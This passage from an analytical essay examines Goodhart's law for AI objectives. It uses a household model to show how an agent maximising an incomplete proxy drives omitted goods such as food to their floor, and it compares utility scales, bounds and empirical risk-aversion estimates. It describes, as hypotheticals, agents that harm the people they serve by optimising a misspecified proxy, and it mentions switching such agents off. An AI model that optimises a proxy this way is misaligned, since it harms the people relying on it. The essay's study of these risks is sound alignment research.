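*Goodhart's law* is the saying "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses it with probabilities. For example, an agent might draw many options at random and keep only those with the best proxy scores. The smaller the share it keeps, the stronger the optimisation. The outcome depends on the *discrepancy*, which is the proxy score minus the true value, and especially on how often very large discrepancies occur. In the weak form of the law, further optimisation becomes useless for the true goal, and in the strong form it does harm. The law is more likely to hold when the discrepancy has a long tail, meaning that very large values are relatively common. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops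 the earlier paper's assumption that the true value and the discrepancy are independent.

The logarithmic household fits this description. Its proxy is ln x, so the discrepancy is −ln y, which is large exactly when food is scarce. It isn't independent of true utility, since both depend on food. If the agent considers all splits of the ten units equally often and keeps those with the most leisure, average true utility changes as follows:

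| splits that the agent keeps | average of ln x + ln y | average of √x + √y |
|---|---|---|
| all | 2.61 | 4.22 |
| top 10 percent | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| top 1 percent | −1.01 | 3.37 |
| top 0.1 percent | −3.30 | 3.23 |

Optimisation harms both households. With logarithmic utility, average utility falls by about 2.30 for each tenfold increase in selection and has no lower limit. With square-root utility, it falls towards 3.16.

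*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. It draws on the results about tails to argue that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for such systems. It adds that when a proxy omits relevant features, optimisation does arbitrarily large damage to those features in return for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy. The household with logarithmic utility is an example of this.

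The tail results do not establish that claim for omitted features in general, because large damage to a feature need not cause a large loss of true utility. In both households the agent cuts food towards zero for tiny gains, but with square-root utility the loss stays below 1.31. Whether the discrepancy has a long tail depends partly on how far true utility can fall, so assuming a long tail means assuming something about the person's values. Maier and colleagues argue that the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that a proxy leaves unconstrained, but adding dimensions doesn't produce a long tail if utility has a lower bound along each of them.

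Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would supply the missing step for utility functions that meet the compactness condition, but Maier and colleagues cite it only as related work and do not state the condition. They concede that the tail results cover particular families of distributions and that nobody can tell in advance which form of the law applies to a given system. That uncertainty, along with the possibility of large finite losses without divergence, can still support their case for a limit on optimisation. Their claim of unlimited loss, however, needs an assumption about human values that they do not defend.

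## How does the physical floor change the size of the loss?

Even if true utility has no lower bound, the loss can be unlimited only if the omitted attribute can physically fall far enough. The household's standing order with the grocer keeps it from falling that far.

### Which comes first, the level or the floor?

Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2, optimisation can bring true utility down to any given level, however low, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. In the household with ten units of money and utility ln x + ln y, an agent that ignores food pushes true utility below −10 only if the floor for food is under about 0.0000045 units. To get below −20, the floor must be under about 2 × 10^(−10) units. No single positive floor is low enough for every level of utility.

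In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, utility cannot fall without bound when the floors are fixed. True utility rises with every attribute, and no attribute can go below its floor, so no feasible state is worse than one with every attribute at its floor. The model assigns a finite utility to every list of real attribute values, including the floors. The compactness condition also gives the best feasible state a finite utility, so the loss is finite.

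With fixed floors, optimising a proxy can't make the person arbitrarily worse off, which is why the theorem requires a low enough floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell overstate the result in their introduction, where they write that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off, whatever the starting state.

Cross and colleagues assume a bounded feasible set and a continuous utility function in their model of attributes, so every loss in it is finite. They call a proxy catastrophic when strong optimisation brings true utility down to its lowest feasible value.

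### How the loss grows as the floor falls

The table gives the household's loss for three floors and three utility functions. In each case the best split is five units of food and five of leisure, but the agent cuts food to the floor and spends the rest on leisure.

| floor for food | loss with ln x + ln y | loss with √x + √y | loss with −1/x − 1/y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 5.52 | 1.21 | 99.7 |
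| 0.000001 | 14.7 | 1.31 | about 1,000,000 |

The three functions use different scales, so losses should be compared only within a column. With the square root, the loss levels off at 1.31 as the floor falls. With −1/x, each tenfold cut in a low floor multiplies the loss by about ten. With the logarithm, each tenfold cut adds about 2.3 to the loss.

Under logarithmic utility, even a very low floor keeps the loss modest. Suppose food is measured in kilograms of rice a week. A grain weighs about 0.02 grams, so true utility falls below −10 only if the agent leaves the household less than about 2.3 grains a week. A single grain would keep utility at about −10.8.

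The loss also depends on how many attributes the proxy omits. Suppose the household values ten other things in the same way as leisure, each with a floor of 0.01 units, and still has ten units of money. An agent that knows only about leisure cuts all ten to their floors. With logarithmic utility, the loss is 42.7, compared with 5.52 when food is the only omission. With square-root utility, the loss from omitting all ten is 6.3. The total loss can therefore be large, though still finite, even if each floor keeps the loss from its own attribute acceptably small.

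### Worse than the best state, better than the start

These losses compare the agent's result with the best feasible state, but a person may care more about whether the agent makes things worse than they were. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the shortfall from the best feasible state and actual proxy loss as the fall from the starting state. His example of happiness x and beauty y shows how much the two can differ.

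In that example, 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. If an agent starts at (3, 3) and maximises only happiness, true utility, x + y, falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2), it reaches the same point, but true utility rises from 4 to about 4.25 because beauty can't fall below zero. Neth writes, "The lower bound rescues us." The best feasible utility is 6.64, so the ideal loss is 2.40 from either start, while the actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2).

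The state (2, 2) uses only 8 of the 20 units of resources, so the agent can spend the other 12 on happiness before it has to reduce beauty. Even so, the gain from this state is easily lost. It would disappear if beauty could fall to −0.26, and with a floor of −1 true utility would end at 3.29. The state (3, 3) uses 16 units, and from there the agent lowers true utility unless the floor for beauty is at least 2.

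The compactness condition holds in this example whatever the starting state, so it can't distinguish the harmful case from the harmless one. Neth therefore proposes other conditions, one of which refers to the starting state.

### Three positions of the floor

A physical floor can be above, at, or below the amount at which utility falls without bound. A single Stone-Geary utility function can illustrate all three cases. If the household's true utility is ln(food − 2) + ln(leisure), utility falls without bound as food approaches two units. The best split between food and leisure gives a utility of 2.77.

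| floor for food | true utility under the leisure proxy | loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | falls to 1.95 | 0.83 |
| 2.1 | falls to −0.24 | 3.01 |
| 2 | falls without limit as food approaches the floor | no limit |
| 1.9 | falls without limit before food reaches the floor | no limit |
| 0 | falls without limit before food reaches the floor | no limit |

Raising the floor from 0 to 1.9 units puts no limit on the loss, but raising it to 2.1 units limits the loss to 3.01. If utility has this shape, the 1.9-unit floor, which is 95 percent of subsistence, protects the household no better than having no floor.

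Oxygen, for example, has a floor above the danger point. Outdoor air is about 21 percent oxygen, which is more than people need. An agent that manages a household budget can't change that, so its objective can safely leave out air.

For the passenger pigeon, a North American bird, the floor was zero. Hunters killed the birds for meat, and nothing guaranteed that any would survive. The last one died in a zoo in 1914. If people valued the species by the logarithm of its numbers, the decline from three billion birds to one lowered their utility by about 22 units, and the death of the last bird lowered it by an infinite amount. This differs from the household's gradual slide because birds come in whole numbers, so utility does not pass through −100 or −1,000 on the way down.

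Drought can push a poor farming region's income below what people need to live, so the floor on that income can lie below the danger point. In *Precaution and a Dismal Theorem*, Yohe and Tol (2007) discuss such cases in climate economics. They describe the usual aversion to risk as marginal utility that rises indefinitely as consumption falls to a subsistence level. In 2003 Tol had simulated climate policy with many regions and found a small probability that declining rainfall would drive some of them to subsistence. Marginal utility there could become infinitely large, so those regions would dominate the whole calculation, however little weight they received.

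### What keeps an attribute above its floor?

In answer to Tol, Yohe proposed raising the floor through an aid programme, run by rich countries solely to keep every region above subsistence. Tol and Yohe tested the proposal in *Infinite uncertainty, forgotten feedbacks, and cost-benefit analysis of climate policy* (2007) and found that it worked, "though perhaps not as robustly as originally thought". With enough aid, the infinite marginal damage disappeared.

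But Yohe and Tol point out that aid needs a donor. If a climate disaster hits every region at once, no country can pay for another's subsistence. The same problem affects any floor that depends on help from other people. Neighbours can feed one household whose agent failed to account for food, but if all the neighbours use the same agent, none of them has food to spare.

Law can also set a floor. European Union law entitles workers to at least four weeks of paid leave a year, so an employer whose scheduling software counts only output can't legally cut their leave to zero. This floor holds only if the employer obeys the law or someone enforces it, and an agent with enough influence might get the law changed.

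Natural floors also depend on how much of the world the agent controls, because an agent with more control can lower more of them. An agent that manages a household can't lower the oxygen in the air, but one that runs a submarine's ventilation can. Neth grants that a lack of control might keep an agent from driving omitted attributes to their minimum, but he thinks it unwise to rely on that always being the case.

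Someone has to keep providing food, sleep, savings and friendship, and an agent that controls the money or time they require can stop providing them. Omitting one of these attributes is therefore more dangerous than omitting air, which has a natural supply that continues whatever people do, even if people need air more urgently.

### When nobody knows the floor

Martin Weitzman (2009) faced a similar dependence on a lower limit when he studied climate disasters. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, he argues that experience alone can't tell us the probabilities of extreme disasters accurately enough to keep the expected marginal utility of consumption finite. He shows this for any utility function whose relative risk aversion (γ in CRRA utility) stays above some positive number. To get a finite answer, he adds an outside limit based on how much consumption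 people would give up to reduce the risk of civilisation's extinction. He acknowledges that the results then depend critically on this number, which is presumably very large.

In Weitzman's argument, it is expected marginal utility that is infinite, and this can happen even when the expected loss is small. Suppose the household doesn't know its floor for food. The floor is half a unit with probability 1/2, a quarter of a unit with probability 1/4, an eighth with probability 1/8, and so on. With logarithmic utility, marginal utility at these floors is 2, 4, 8 and so on, so each possibility adds 1 to expected marginal utility, which is therefore infinite. But the expected loss is 2.34, and an extra hundredth of a unit of food, whatever the floor turned out to be, would raise the household's expected utility by just 0.08.

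With −1/x in place of the logarithm, the expected loss is also infinite, even though every possible floor gives a finite loss. Uncertainty about the floor can make the expected loss infinite under logarithmic utility too, but only if the floor might be far lower than −1/x requires. For example, the floor could be 10^(−2) with probability 1/2, 10^(−4) with probability 1/4, 10^(−8) with probability 1/8, and so on, with the exponent doubling each time. The tenth possibility has a probability of about one in a thousand, and its floor has more than a thousand zeros after the decimal point.

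### An agent that stops early

Theorem 2 also doesn't determine how fast true utility falls. Suppose two agents start from five units each of food and leisure, and both shift whatever they take from food to leisure. One halves the household's food every week, while the other leaves 5/(1 + t) units after t weeks. With no floor above zero, both approach the highest possible score, so the theorem applies to both. The agent that halves the food brings true utility below −10 in 21 weeks, but the slower agent needs 1.1 million weeks, about 21,000 years. After one year of the slower agent, 0.094 units of food remain and true utility is −0.07, about the same as with a standing order of that size.

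Neth notes that we can't infer anything about the rate without substantive assumptions about the agent's path. He suggests stopping the agent as soon as true utility starts to fall, then looking for a better proxy. This requires someone to notice the fall and be able to switch the agent off. The fall is hard to notice if the harm comes late or if nobody can measure the omitted attribute.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in the worst case for this kind of supervision, where the agent can change the world at any speed, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately. In their proof, the agent could destroy an enormous amount of an omitted attribute in the first moment while gaining almost nothing for the proxy. A floor limits this loss. If the household starts with five units each of food and leisure and has a standing order for 0.1 units of food, the worst such an agent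 can do is destroy 4.9 units of food without gaining any leisure. True utility then drops from 3.22 to −0.69, a finite loss that the household can weigh against the benefits of letting the agent run.

Limits on what the agent can do have a similar effect. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, however little information about the true objective a designer can pass on, some proxy improves on the present state if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. The result guarantees only that such a proxy exists. For the household that starts with eight units of food and two of leisure, the leisure proxy improves on the starting state if the agent can move fewer than six units of money.

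## Does the infinity belong to the values or to the utility scale?

The household's true utility, ln x + ln y, is the logarithm of the product xy, where x is leisure and y is food. A product rises exactly when its logarithm rises, so the two functions rank all bundles with some of both goods in the same order. A household that maximised xy would still split its ten units of money five and five. But as an agent removes the food, xy falls only from 25 to 0, whereas ln x + ln y falls without bound. We can't tell from choices between sure bundles which function is the household's true utility, and so we can't tell whether its loss has a limit.

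Whether the Inada condition at zero holds also depends on the utility scale. The functions xy and √(xy), where x is food and y is leisure, rank bundles identically. But for a household with five units of leisure and no food, the marginal utility of food is 5 under xy and infinite under √(xy).

A change of scale can't produce an infinite loss for every household. With √x + √y, nine units of leisure and no food give a utility of 3, and one unit of each gives 2. Any function with the same ranking must give the first bundle the higher number, so it can't fall to minus infinity as food runs out while leisure stays at nine units. A scale on which utility falls without bound as food runs out, whatever the amount of leisure, exists only if food is essential. If food is essential and utility is continuous, the logarithm of utility measured from its lowest value is such a scale. The household's ranking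 therefore determines whether food is essential, but it doesn't settle whether running out of food is infinitely bad.

### Gambles and the size of a loss

Economists usually use choices between gambles to give meaning to the size of a utility difference. In expected utility theory, as in Bernoulli's theory, a person ranks gambles by their average utility. Suppose our household can have three units of each attribute for certain, or toss a coin for five of each or one of each. If its utility is xy, the sure bundle is worth 9 and the coin toss 13 on average, so it chooses the coin toss. If its utility is ln x + ln y, the sure bundle is worth 2.20 and the coin toss 1.61 on average, so it takes the sure bundle. Two households that always make the same purchases can therefore still choose differently between gambles.

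Two utility functions lead to the same choices among all gambles only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The unit and zero point are still conventions, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. But stretching and shifting a function that has a lower bound never removes the bound, so choices among gambles can distinguish xy, which has a lower bound when x and y are positive, from ln x + ln y, which does not.

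Of all the functions that rank bundles as xy does, only ln x + ln y and its stretched or shifted versions are the sum of a term for food and a term for leisure. This makes the logarithm the tidiest scale, which is another reason one might prefer it. But the sum reflects only how the household trades one attribute for the other. A tenfold rise in leisure makes up for any tenfold cut in food, but we can't infer from this what risks the household would take with its food.

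### Any chance of nothing

Expected utility theory includes a *continuity axiom*. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, they must also prefer to B some gamble between A and C in which the chance of C is above zero. Let A be five units of each attribute, B one unit of each, and C ten units of leisure with no food. If having no food has a utility of minus infinity, so does every gamble with any chance of C. The household would therefore choose B even over a gamble that yields C one time in a trillion and A otherwise, which violates the axiom. It would also be indifferent between a 1 percent and a 99 percent chance of having no food, because both have an expected utility of minus infinity.

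A floor above zero avoids this problem. Suppose food is measured in kilograms of rice a week and can't fall below 0.000001 units, a twentieth of a grain. A household with five units each of food and leisure considers a gamble that will probably give it 65 percent more of both, but might leave it where the leisure proxy would, with food at the floor and almost ten units of leisure. With logarithmic utility, the gain raises utility by 1.00 and the fall lowers it by 14.7, so the household accepts up to about a 6 percent chance of disaster.

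All five functions in the table rank bundles that contain some of both attributes in the same order. The last two columns give the largest chance of disaster that the household would accept in exchange for 65 percent more of both.

| True utility | Lower bound | Floor of 0.000001 | Floor of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 0 | 63% | 63% |
| √(xy) | 0 | 39% | 39% |
| xy/(1 + xy) | 0 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
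| ln x + ln y | none | 6.4% | no chance at all |
| −1/(xy) | none | 1 in 4 million | no chance at all |

A utility function with a lower bound doesn't have to make people reckless. The household with utility xy/(1 + xy) is more careful than the one with logarithmic utility unless the floor is below about 10^(−17) units.

If the loss is unlimited, then for any given gain and any chance of disaster above zero, the household refuses the gamble when the floor is low enough. With logarithmic utility, the household would refuse a one-in-a-million chance of disaster for the same gain only if the floor had about 435,000 zeros after the decimal point. It would take the gamble if the floor were any amount of food that could physically exist.

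### Menger, Arrow and the case for bounded utility

The Austrian mathematician Karl Menger argued in 1934 that utility must have an upper bound. He changed the payments in Bernoulli's coin game so that even logarithmic utility gives it infinite value. If the ticket was free and the first head comes on toss n, the player's wealth is multiplied by e^(2^n), which is 7.4 for the first toss, 55 for the second and 2,981 for the third. The logarithm of wealth then rises by 2, 4, 8 and so on, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each possible toss adds 1 to expected utility, so the total is infinite. According to the HET Website, diminishing marginal utility can't solve every such puzzle, because one can always choose payments that grow fast enough to offset it.

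Menger's argument concerns gains and requires utility to have an upper bound, while the argument about an omitted attribute requires utility to have no lower bound. The function −1/x meets both requirements for positive x, because it stays below 0 but falls without limit as x nears zero. Gao and Powers (2017) apply the same reasoning to a version of the game with losses, such as an insurance customer might face, and it implies that utility is bounded below. They mention two possible criticisms of this version, that losses with an infinite average don't exist in the real world and that the original paradox draws its force from empirical observation.

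Kenneth Arrow concluded that if preferences satisfy continuity for every possible gamble, utility must be bounded above and below. To see why, suppose the household's leisure is fixed and its food is e^(−2) units with probability 1/2, e^(−4) with probability 1/4, e^(−8) with probability 1/8, and so on. The household always has some food, and the chance of having at least 0.0003 units is 7 in 8. But the expected logarithm of food is −1 − 1 − 1 and so on, which is minus infinity. The household would rather have a billionth of a unit for certain, and any chance of facing this gamble is worse for it than any sure positive bundle. Continuity fails again, even though zero is not among the outcomes. Such a gamble exists for any utility function without a lower bound.

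Arrow's conclusion excludes the whole CRRA family. Utility rises without limit as consumption grows when γ is below 1, falls without limit near zero when γ is above 1, and does both in the logarithmic case. *A Note on the Representation of Bounded Utility Functions Defined on [a, ∞)* (2009), citing Arrow, raises this objection to the power functions that most economists had proposed for investors. Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, quotes an economist named Ryan, who complained in 1974 that Arrow's restriction seemed to rule out "many of the most convenient forms", including the logarithm.

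Peters himself thinks Menger made a mistake. Someone who stakes a whole fortune on Menger's game can't lose, because even the worst result, a head on the first toss, pays 6.4 times the player's wealth. Yet Menger found it obvious that no normal person would stake that much. Peters adds that Menger counted the infinite expected gain but overlooked an infinite loss. In Bernoulli's calculation, buying the ticket lowers the player's utility, and spending the whole fortune on it lowers utility by an infinite amount.

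This defeats Menger's example, but a small change restores his point. If a head on the first toss pays nothing, a player with logarithmic utility would still give 99.9 percent of a fortune for the ticket, despite an even chance of being left with only a thousandth of it. The logarithm's infinite drop at zero stops the player only from staking the whole fortune.

Peters also offers a different reason for using the logarithm. Wealth can earn more wealth, so over time it grows by multiplication, and the average growth rate of a single fortune is an average of logarithms. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) develops this idea into a rule for gambles that needs no utility function. The minus infinity at zero then has a literal meaning, because a fortune once multiplied by zero never recovers. The reasoning applies to a bank balance or a flock of pigeons, but not to meals or outings, since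 this week's outing doesn't multiply next week's.

Others accept unbounded utility and restrict the gambles. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) gives axioms that allow unbounded utility for sets of gambles that all have finite expected utility. The statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, using axioms that imply bounded utility. Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics"* (1993) extends Savage's approach to unbounded utility. The online essay *Utility need not be bounded* modifies Savage's axioms to admit gambles of infinite value only as "second-class citizens", much as mathematicians treat functions whose integral is infinite.

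These constructions show that someone can have logarithmic utility over positive amounts without contradiction. They don't justify assigning minus infinity to zero, because Fishburn's utilities are real numbers. A household also can't always restrict the gambles it faces. If it doesn't know how far its agent can reduce its food, it can't choose the probabilities of the outcomes.

Evidence about behaviour doesn't show that utility is bounded either. Seidl (2012), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, writes that the various solutions to the paradox are disguised attempts to provide the behavioural justification that bounded utility lacks. As with savings and hours of work, observed choices among positive amounts can't show whether utility has a lower bound.

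The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* discusses another response, which is to ignore very small probabilities. The household would then no longer have to refuse every gamble with a one-in-a-trillion chance of no food. But this wouldn't limit the loss from an incomplete proxy, because a strong optimiser drives the omitted attribute to its floor with near certainty.

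### Harm that doesn't depend on the scale

The compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If utility never fell below some number m, every feasible state would have a utility of at least m, and without the floors on the attributes, the set of feasible states is unbounded and therefore not compact. Neth objects that unbounded utility has its own problems in decisions under uncertainty, and that proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

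To show this, Neth takes his example of happiness x and beauty y and replaces x + y with the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−(x+y))), which lies between 0 and 1 and rises whenever x + y does. The best feasible state is still about 3.32 of each, and an agent that maximises only happiness still ends up with zero beauty. The same change in the world lowers true utility from 0.9987 to 0.9859 on the new scale and from 6.64 to 4.25 on the old one. Applied to the household's ln x + ln y, the sigmoid gives xy/(1 + xy), the most cautious of the bounded functions in the table of gambles.

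Neth proposes two conditions that concern only how states rank:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted attribute is above its floor in the starting state, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state.

Minimal Balance and Actual Balance each combine with the theorem that optimising the proxy drives every omitted attribute to its floor. Under Minimal Balance, every best state has some omitted attribute above its floor, so the agent can't end at a best state. Under Actual Balance, the agent ends at a state worse than the one it started from. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance because a best state is at least as good as the starting state, so it can't have every omitted attribute at its floor.

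The conditions require different amounts of information about utility. Stretching or shifting the utility scale doesn't affect whether Compactness holds, but some other changes that preserve the ranking do, as the sigmoid shows. Actual Balance is unaffected by any change that preserves the ranking. Minimal Balance is unaffected even by changes to the ranking, as long as the best states stay the same.

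For the household that prefers more of xy, the best split has five units of food, so Minimal Balance holds whenever the floor for food is below five. Actual Balance also depends on where the household starts. If it starts with eight units of food and two of leisure, Actual Balance holds if the floor is below two, so an agent with the standing order of 0.1 units makes it worse off. But a household that starts with half a unit of food, one of leisure and the rest of its money unspent gains from the same agent.

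Neither condition follows from compactness. In one of Neth's examples, compactness holds, but the omitted attribute takes so many resources to raise that the best feasible state leaves it at its minimum. Optimizing a proxy that ignores the attribute therefore leads to that state.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The condition is that every feasible life with food at its floor is worse than the present one, and we already know that the agent will drive food to its floor, so the harm follows almost immediately. But the condition is easier to check than compactness, because the household only has to ask whether it would exchange what it has now for any life that its money could buy with food at the floor. Neth defends the condition by arguing that the world is already at least somewhat well-rounded, so neglecting everything we can't measure would spoil something that matters.

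If food is essential and its floor is zero, Actual Balance holds from every starting state with some of both attributes. More generally, for any bundle with some of both, however poor, a low enough floor means that the agent leaves the household worse off than it would be with that bundle. For example, with food below 0.00001 units and almost ten of leisure, the household would rather have a hundredth of a unit of each. The unlimited loss implies nothing more than this about the household's ranking, and the same property holds for both ln x + ln y and xy. It fails for √x + √y, because an agent that omits food can never leave a household with that utility worse off than it would be with 2.5 units of each.

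### Proxies that mention everything

Cross and colleagues don't need infinite losses either. They call the proxies discussed earlier that include every attribute but may trade them off at the wrong rates *tradeoff proxies*. In a bounded feasible set, every state on the frontier is the unique optimum of some tradeoff proxy.

For the household, weighted logarithms are enough, because the agent spends in proportion to the weights. If the agent maximises 9.99 ln x + 0.01 ln y, the household gets a hundredth of a unit of food, even though the objective includes food. For a frontier of any shape, Cross and colleagues construct a surface of equal proxy scores that touches the feasible set only at the chosen state. Since the result depends on which states are on the frontier and how people rank them, it holds under any change of scale that preserves the ranking.

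A tradeoff proxy does offer some protection. The agent has no reason to waste anything, so it never ends in a state where it could have more of one attribute without having less of another. If more of each attribute is always strictly better, the household's worst feasible state is to have as little as possible of both, and no tradeoff proxy leads there. A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if that state is on the frontier, with no feasible state below it. Cross and colleagues regard such feasible sets as possible but unnatural.

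They also consider tests that compare the agent's values with people's values state by state. In their railway example, an agent controls two switches with four combined settings, one of which makes two trains collide. The agent can agree with people about the other three settings and still rate the collision highest. With a continuous range of states, the agent's values can match people's values within any chosen tolerance almost everywhere and still have a thin spike at the worst state, which a strong optimiser finds.

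Such proxies exist, but that doesn't make them likely, and Cross and colleagues say that the spiked ones are not particularly natural. Estimating how likely a bad proxy is requires a probability for each proxy that training might produce. They consider giving simpler functions higher probability, but then the probability of any particular function can be made as large or small as one likes by changing the formal language used to measure simplicity. The shopping model described earlier is more specific about probabilities, and random errors in its weights do limited damage on average.

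### The loss in money

We can measure the harm without relying on the utility scale by finding the budget at which an agent following the household's full true utility would leave it as well off as the leisure proxy does. The household's actual budget is ten units.

| floor for food | equivalent budget, ln x + ln y or xy | equivalent budget, √x + √y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 8.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.99 | 5.99 |
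| 0.01 | 0.63 | 5.32 |
| 0.000001 | 0.006 | 5.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 5.00 |

Measured this way, no loss can exceed the whole budget. When food is essential, omitting it can cost the household all its money. When utility is √x + √y, omitting food costs at most half the budget, though omitting more attributes costs more. A household that values eleven things by their square roots but mentions only one can end up no better off than it would be with 0.91 units of money.

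These figures also show what a better objective is worth. Neth compares the loss from a proxy with the cost of finding and maximising true utility, which requires a scale on which sizes matter. For a sure loss, the household can make the comparison in money instead. With a floor of 0.1 units, it should be willing to pay up to 8.01 of its ten units for an agent with a complete objective.

The utility scale matters again if the household isn't sure whether its agent has overlooked food. With a floor of zero and logarithmic utility, the household should never use an agent that has any chance of having overlooked food, however useful the agent is otherwise. If utility is xy/(1 + xy) instead, the household should accept up to a 2.4 percent chance that the agent has overlooked food if the agent would otherwise give it 65 percent more of everything.

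## Do people's preferences behave this way near zero?

Within the CRRA family, utility has no lower bound when γ is at least 1. Economists have published thousands of estimates of γ, but most describe people with ordinary incomes. The argument about an omitted attribute concerns people who have almost none of something.

### How curved is utility at ordinary incomes?

Many of the estimates come from how households save. When the interest rate rises, households that don't mind uneven consumption spend less now and more later. The *elasticity of intertemporal substitution* measures this response as the number of percentage points by which consumption growth rises when the real interest rate rises by one point. For CRRA utility it equals 1/γ, so logarithmic utility implies an elasticity of 1.

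In *Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, Havranek (2013) collected 2,735 estimates of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution from 169 published studies. The estimates average 0.5, and those in the five leading economics journals average 0.9. He writes that logarithmic utility would have seemed a good approximation if he had stopped at these averages.

But a negative elasticity contradicts the theory, so researchers who find one tend to try another method or leave the result unpublished. They have no similar way to tell when an estimate is too high. Imprecise studies therefore report larger elasticities than precise ones, and Havranek uses this pattern to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. The corrected mean is about zero for national data and 0.3 to 0.4 for households that own assets. He trusts the figure for asset owners more, because the method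 assumes that people can move money between years. That figure corresponds to a γ of roughly 2.5 to 3.3. He also finds that elasticities above 0.8 conflict with most of the evidence, which would rule out logarithmic utility.

In a CRRA function, γ also measures aversion to risk. Some models measure the two traits separately, because a person might dislike gambles but not mind lean years. In *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022) gathered 1,021 estimates of risk aversion from 92 studies that separate the two traits. The raw averages are 7.5 in economics and 45 in finance. After correction for selective reporting, the means fall to about 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. The published version, *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025), gives the same figures.

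Elminejad and colleagues warn against treating a mean of 1 as support for the logarithm, because the logarithm also requires an elasticity of substitution over time of 1, and the evidence points to about a third. The mean is also uncertain, since five correction methods give values between 0.37 and 1.17 for economics. The method they consider conceptually best suited to these data gives the lowest of these values, and it gives a value below 1 for finance too.

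Saving behavior therefore implies a γ above 1, while estimates from choices under risk are around 1, some above and some below. The risk estimates matter more here, because choices between gambles give meaning to the size of a utility loss. But they don't settle whether utility has a lower bound, since it has one only if γ is below 1.

### Curvature among the poor

Better estimates of γ wouldn't settle the question, because curvature can change as people get poorer. For example, Stone-Geary utility, ln(c − 2), falls without bound as total consumption c nears two units, while ln(c + 1) equals 0 when consumption is zero. To show how much curvature changes, the table gives the γ an economist would measure at each level of consumption, which is c/(c − 2) for the first function and c/(c + 1) for the second.

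| consumption | measured γ, ln(c − 2) | measured γ, ln(c + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 0.71 |

At 20 units both functions look logarithmic, and no existing method could reliably distinguish a curvature of 1.11 from one of 0.95. The two functions differ widely among the poor, so the useful evidence is how curvature varies with income.

Havranek, Horvath and colleagues (2013), in *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution*, looked for such variation in the same 2,735 estimates, which cover 104 countries. They found larger elasticities in richer countries, and elasticities about 0.21 higher in studies of rich households or asset owners than in other studies. A smaller elasticity among the poor means a larger γ, as with ln(c − 2). One explanation they discuss is that poor people spend more of their money on necessities,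 which are hard to postpone.

This is some evidence that utility becomes steeper as consumption falls towards a subsistence level. It isn't strong evidence, because poor households also find it harder to borrow, and a household that can't borrow responds little to interest rates whatever its utility function. Share ownership also explains the differences between countries better than income does. Even the poorest households in such data have enough to live on, so the measurements don't cover consumption near zero.

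### Goods that households don't buy

Supermarkets stock tens of thousands of products, and most households never buy most of them. This is hard to reconcile with an Inada condition on each good. If the marginal utility of every product rose without bound as consumption approached zero, a household with any income would buy a little of everything, however high the price.

Marketing researchers had to deal with this because they study shopping baskets full of zeros. Jaehwan Kim, Greg Allenby and Peter Rossi, in *Modeling Consumer Demand for Variety* (2002), added a positive constant to the amount of each good before applying a concave function, and they fitted the model to purchases of yoghurt. Chandra Bhat developed the approach further and applied it to free time, since people also spend no time at all on most activities. In one version of his model, an amount x of a good adds

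w · g · ln(x/g + 1)

to utility, where w and g are positive constants. The slope is w when x is zero and half of that when x equals g. A household buys the good only if w divided by the price exceeds what the same money would add elsewhere.

Suppose a household has ten units of money and a utility of ln(bread) + 0.2 ln(yoghurt + 1), and bread costs one unit. The household buys 0.83 pots of yoghurt if a pot costs one unit, and none if a pot costs two or more. If the yoghurt term were 0.2 ln(yoghurt) instead, the household would spend 1.67 units on yoghurt at any price, so it would still buy 1/600 of a pot at a thousand units a pot.

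Shops don't sell a six-hundredth of a pot, so package sizes could explain the zeros under square-root utility, where the first whole pot adds only a finite amount of utility. They can't explain the zeros under logarithmic utility, because a household that valued having no yoghurt at minus infinity would buy a full pot whenever it could afford one and still have some money left for bread.

The evidence against the Inada condition is therefore good for single products, but it doesn't carry over to nutrition. Kelvin Lancaster argued in 1966 that people want goods for their characteristics, and many foods provide nutrition. Suppose utility is ln(bread + rice). With five units of bread and no rice, the marginal utility of rice is 0.2, the same as that of bread, so a household buys no rice if it costs more than bread. Yet the household's utility falls without bound as its total bread and rice nears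 zero. Buying no rice is therefore compatible with infinite marginal utility for food as a whole. Similarly, Bhat's models often include one good that everybody buys, usually all other spending combined, and leave out the added constant for it.

So the answer depends on how finely we divide the world into attributes. An agent whose objective includes nutrition but not rice can do little harm by cutting out rice. But even some fairly broad attributes are at zero in many contented lives. Many people never travel abroad, keep a pet or play an instrument, though they could afford to. For them, the first unit of these things can't have infinite value.

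### The price of a small risk of death

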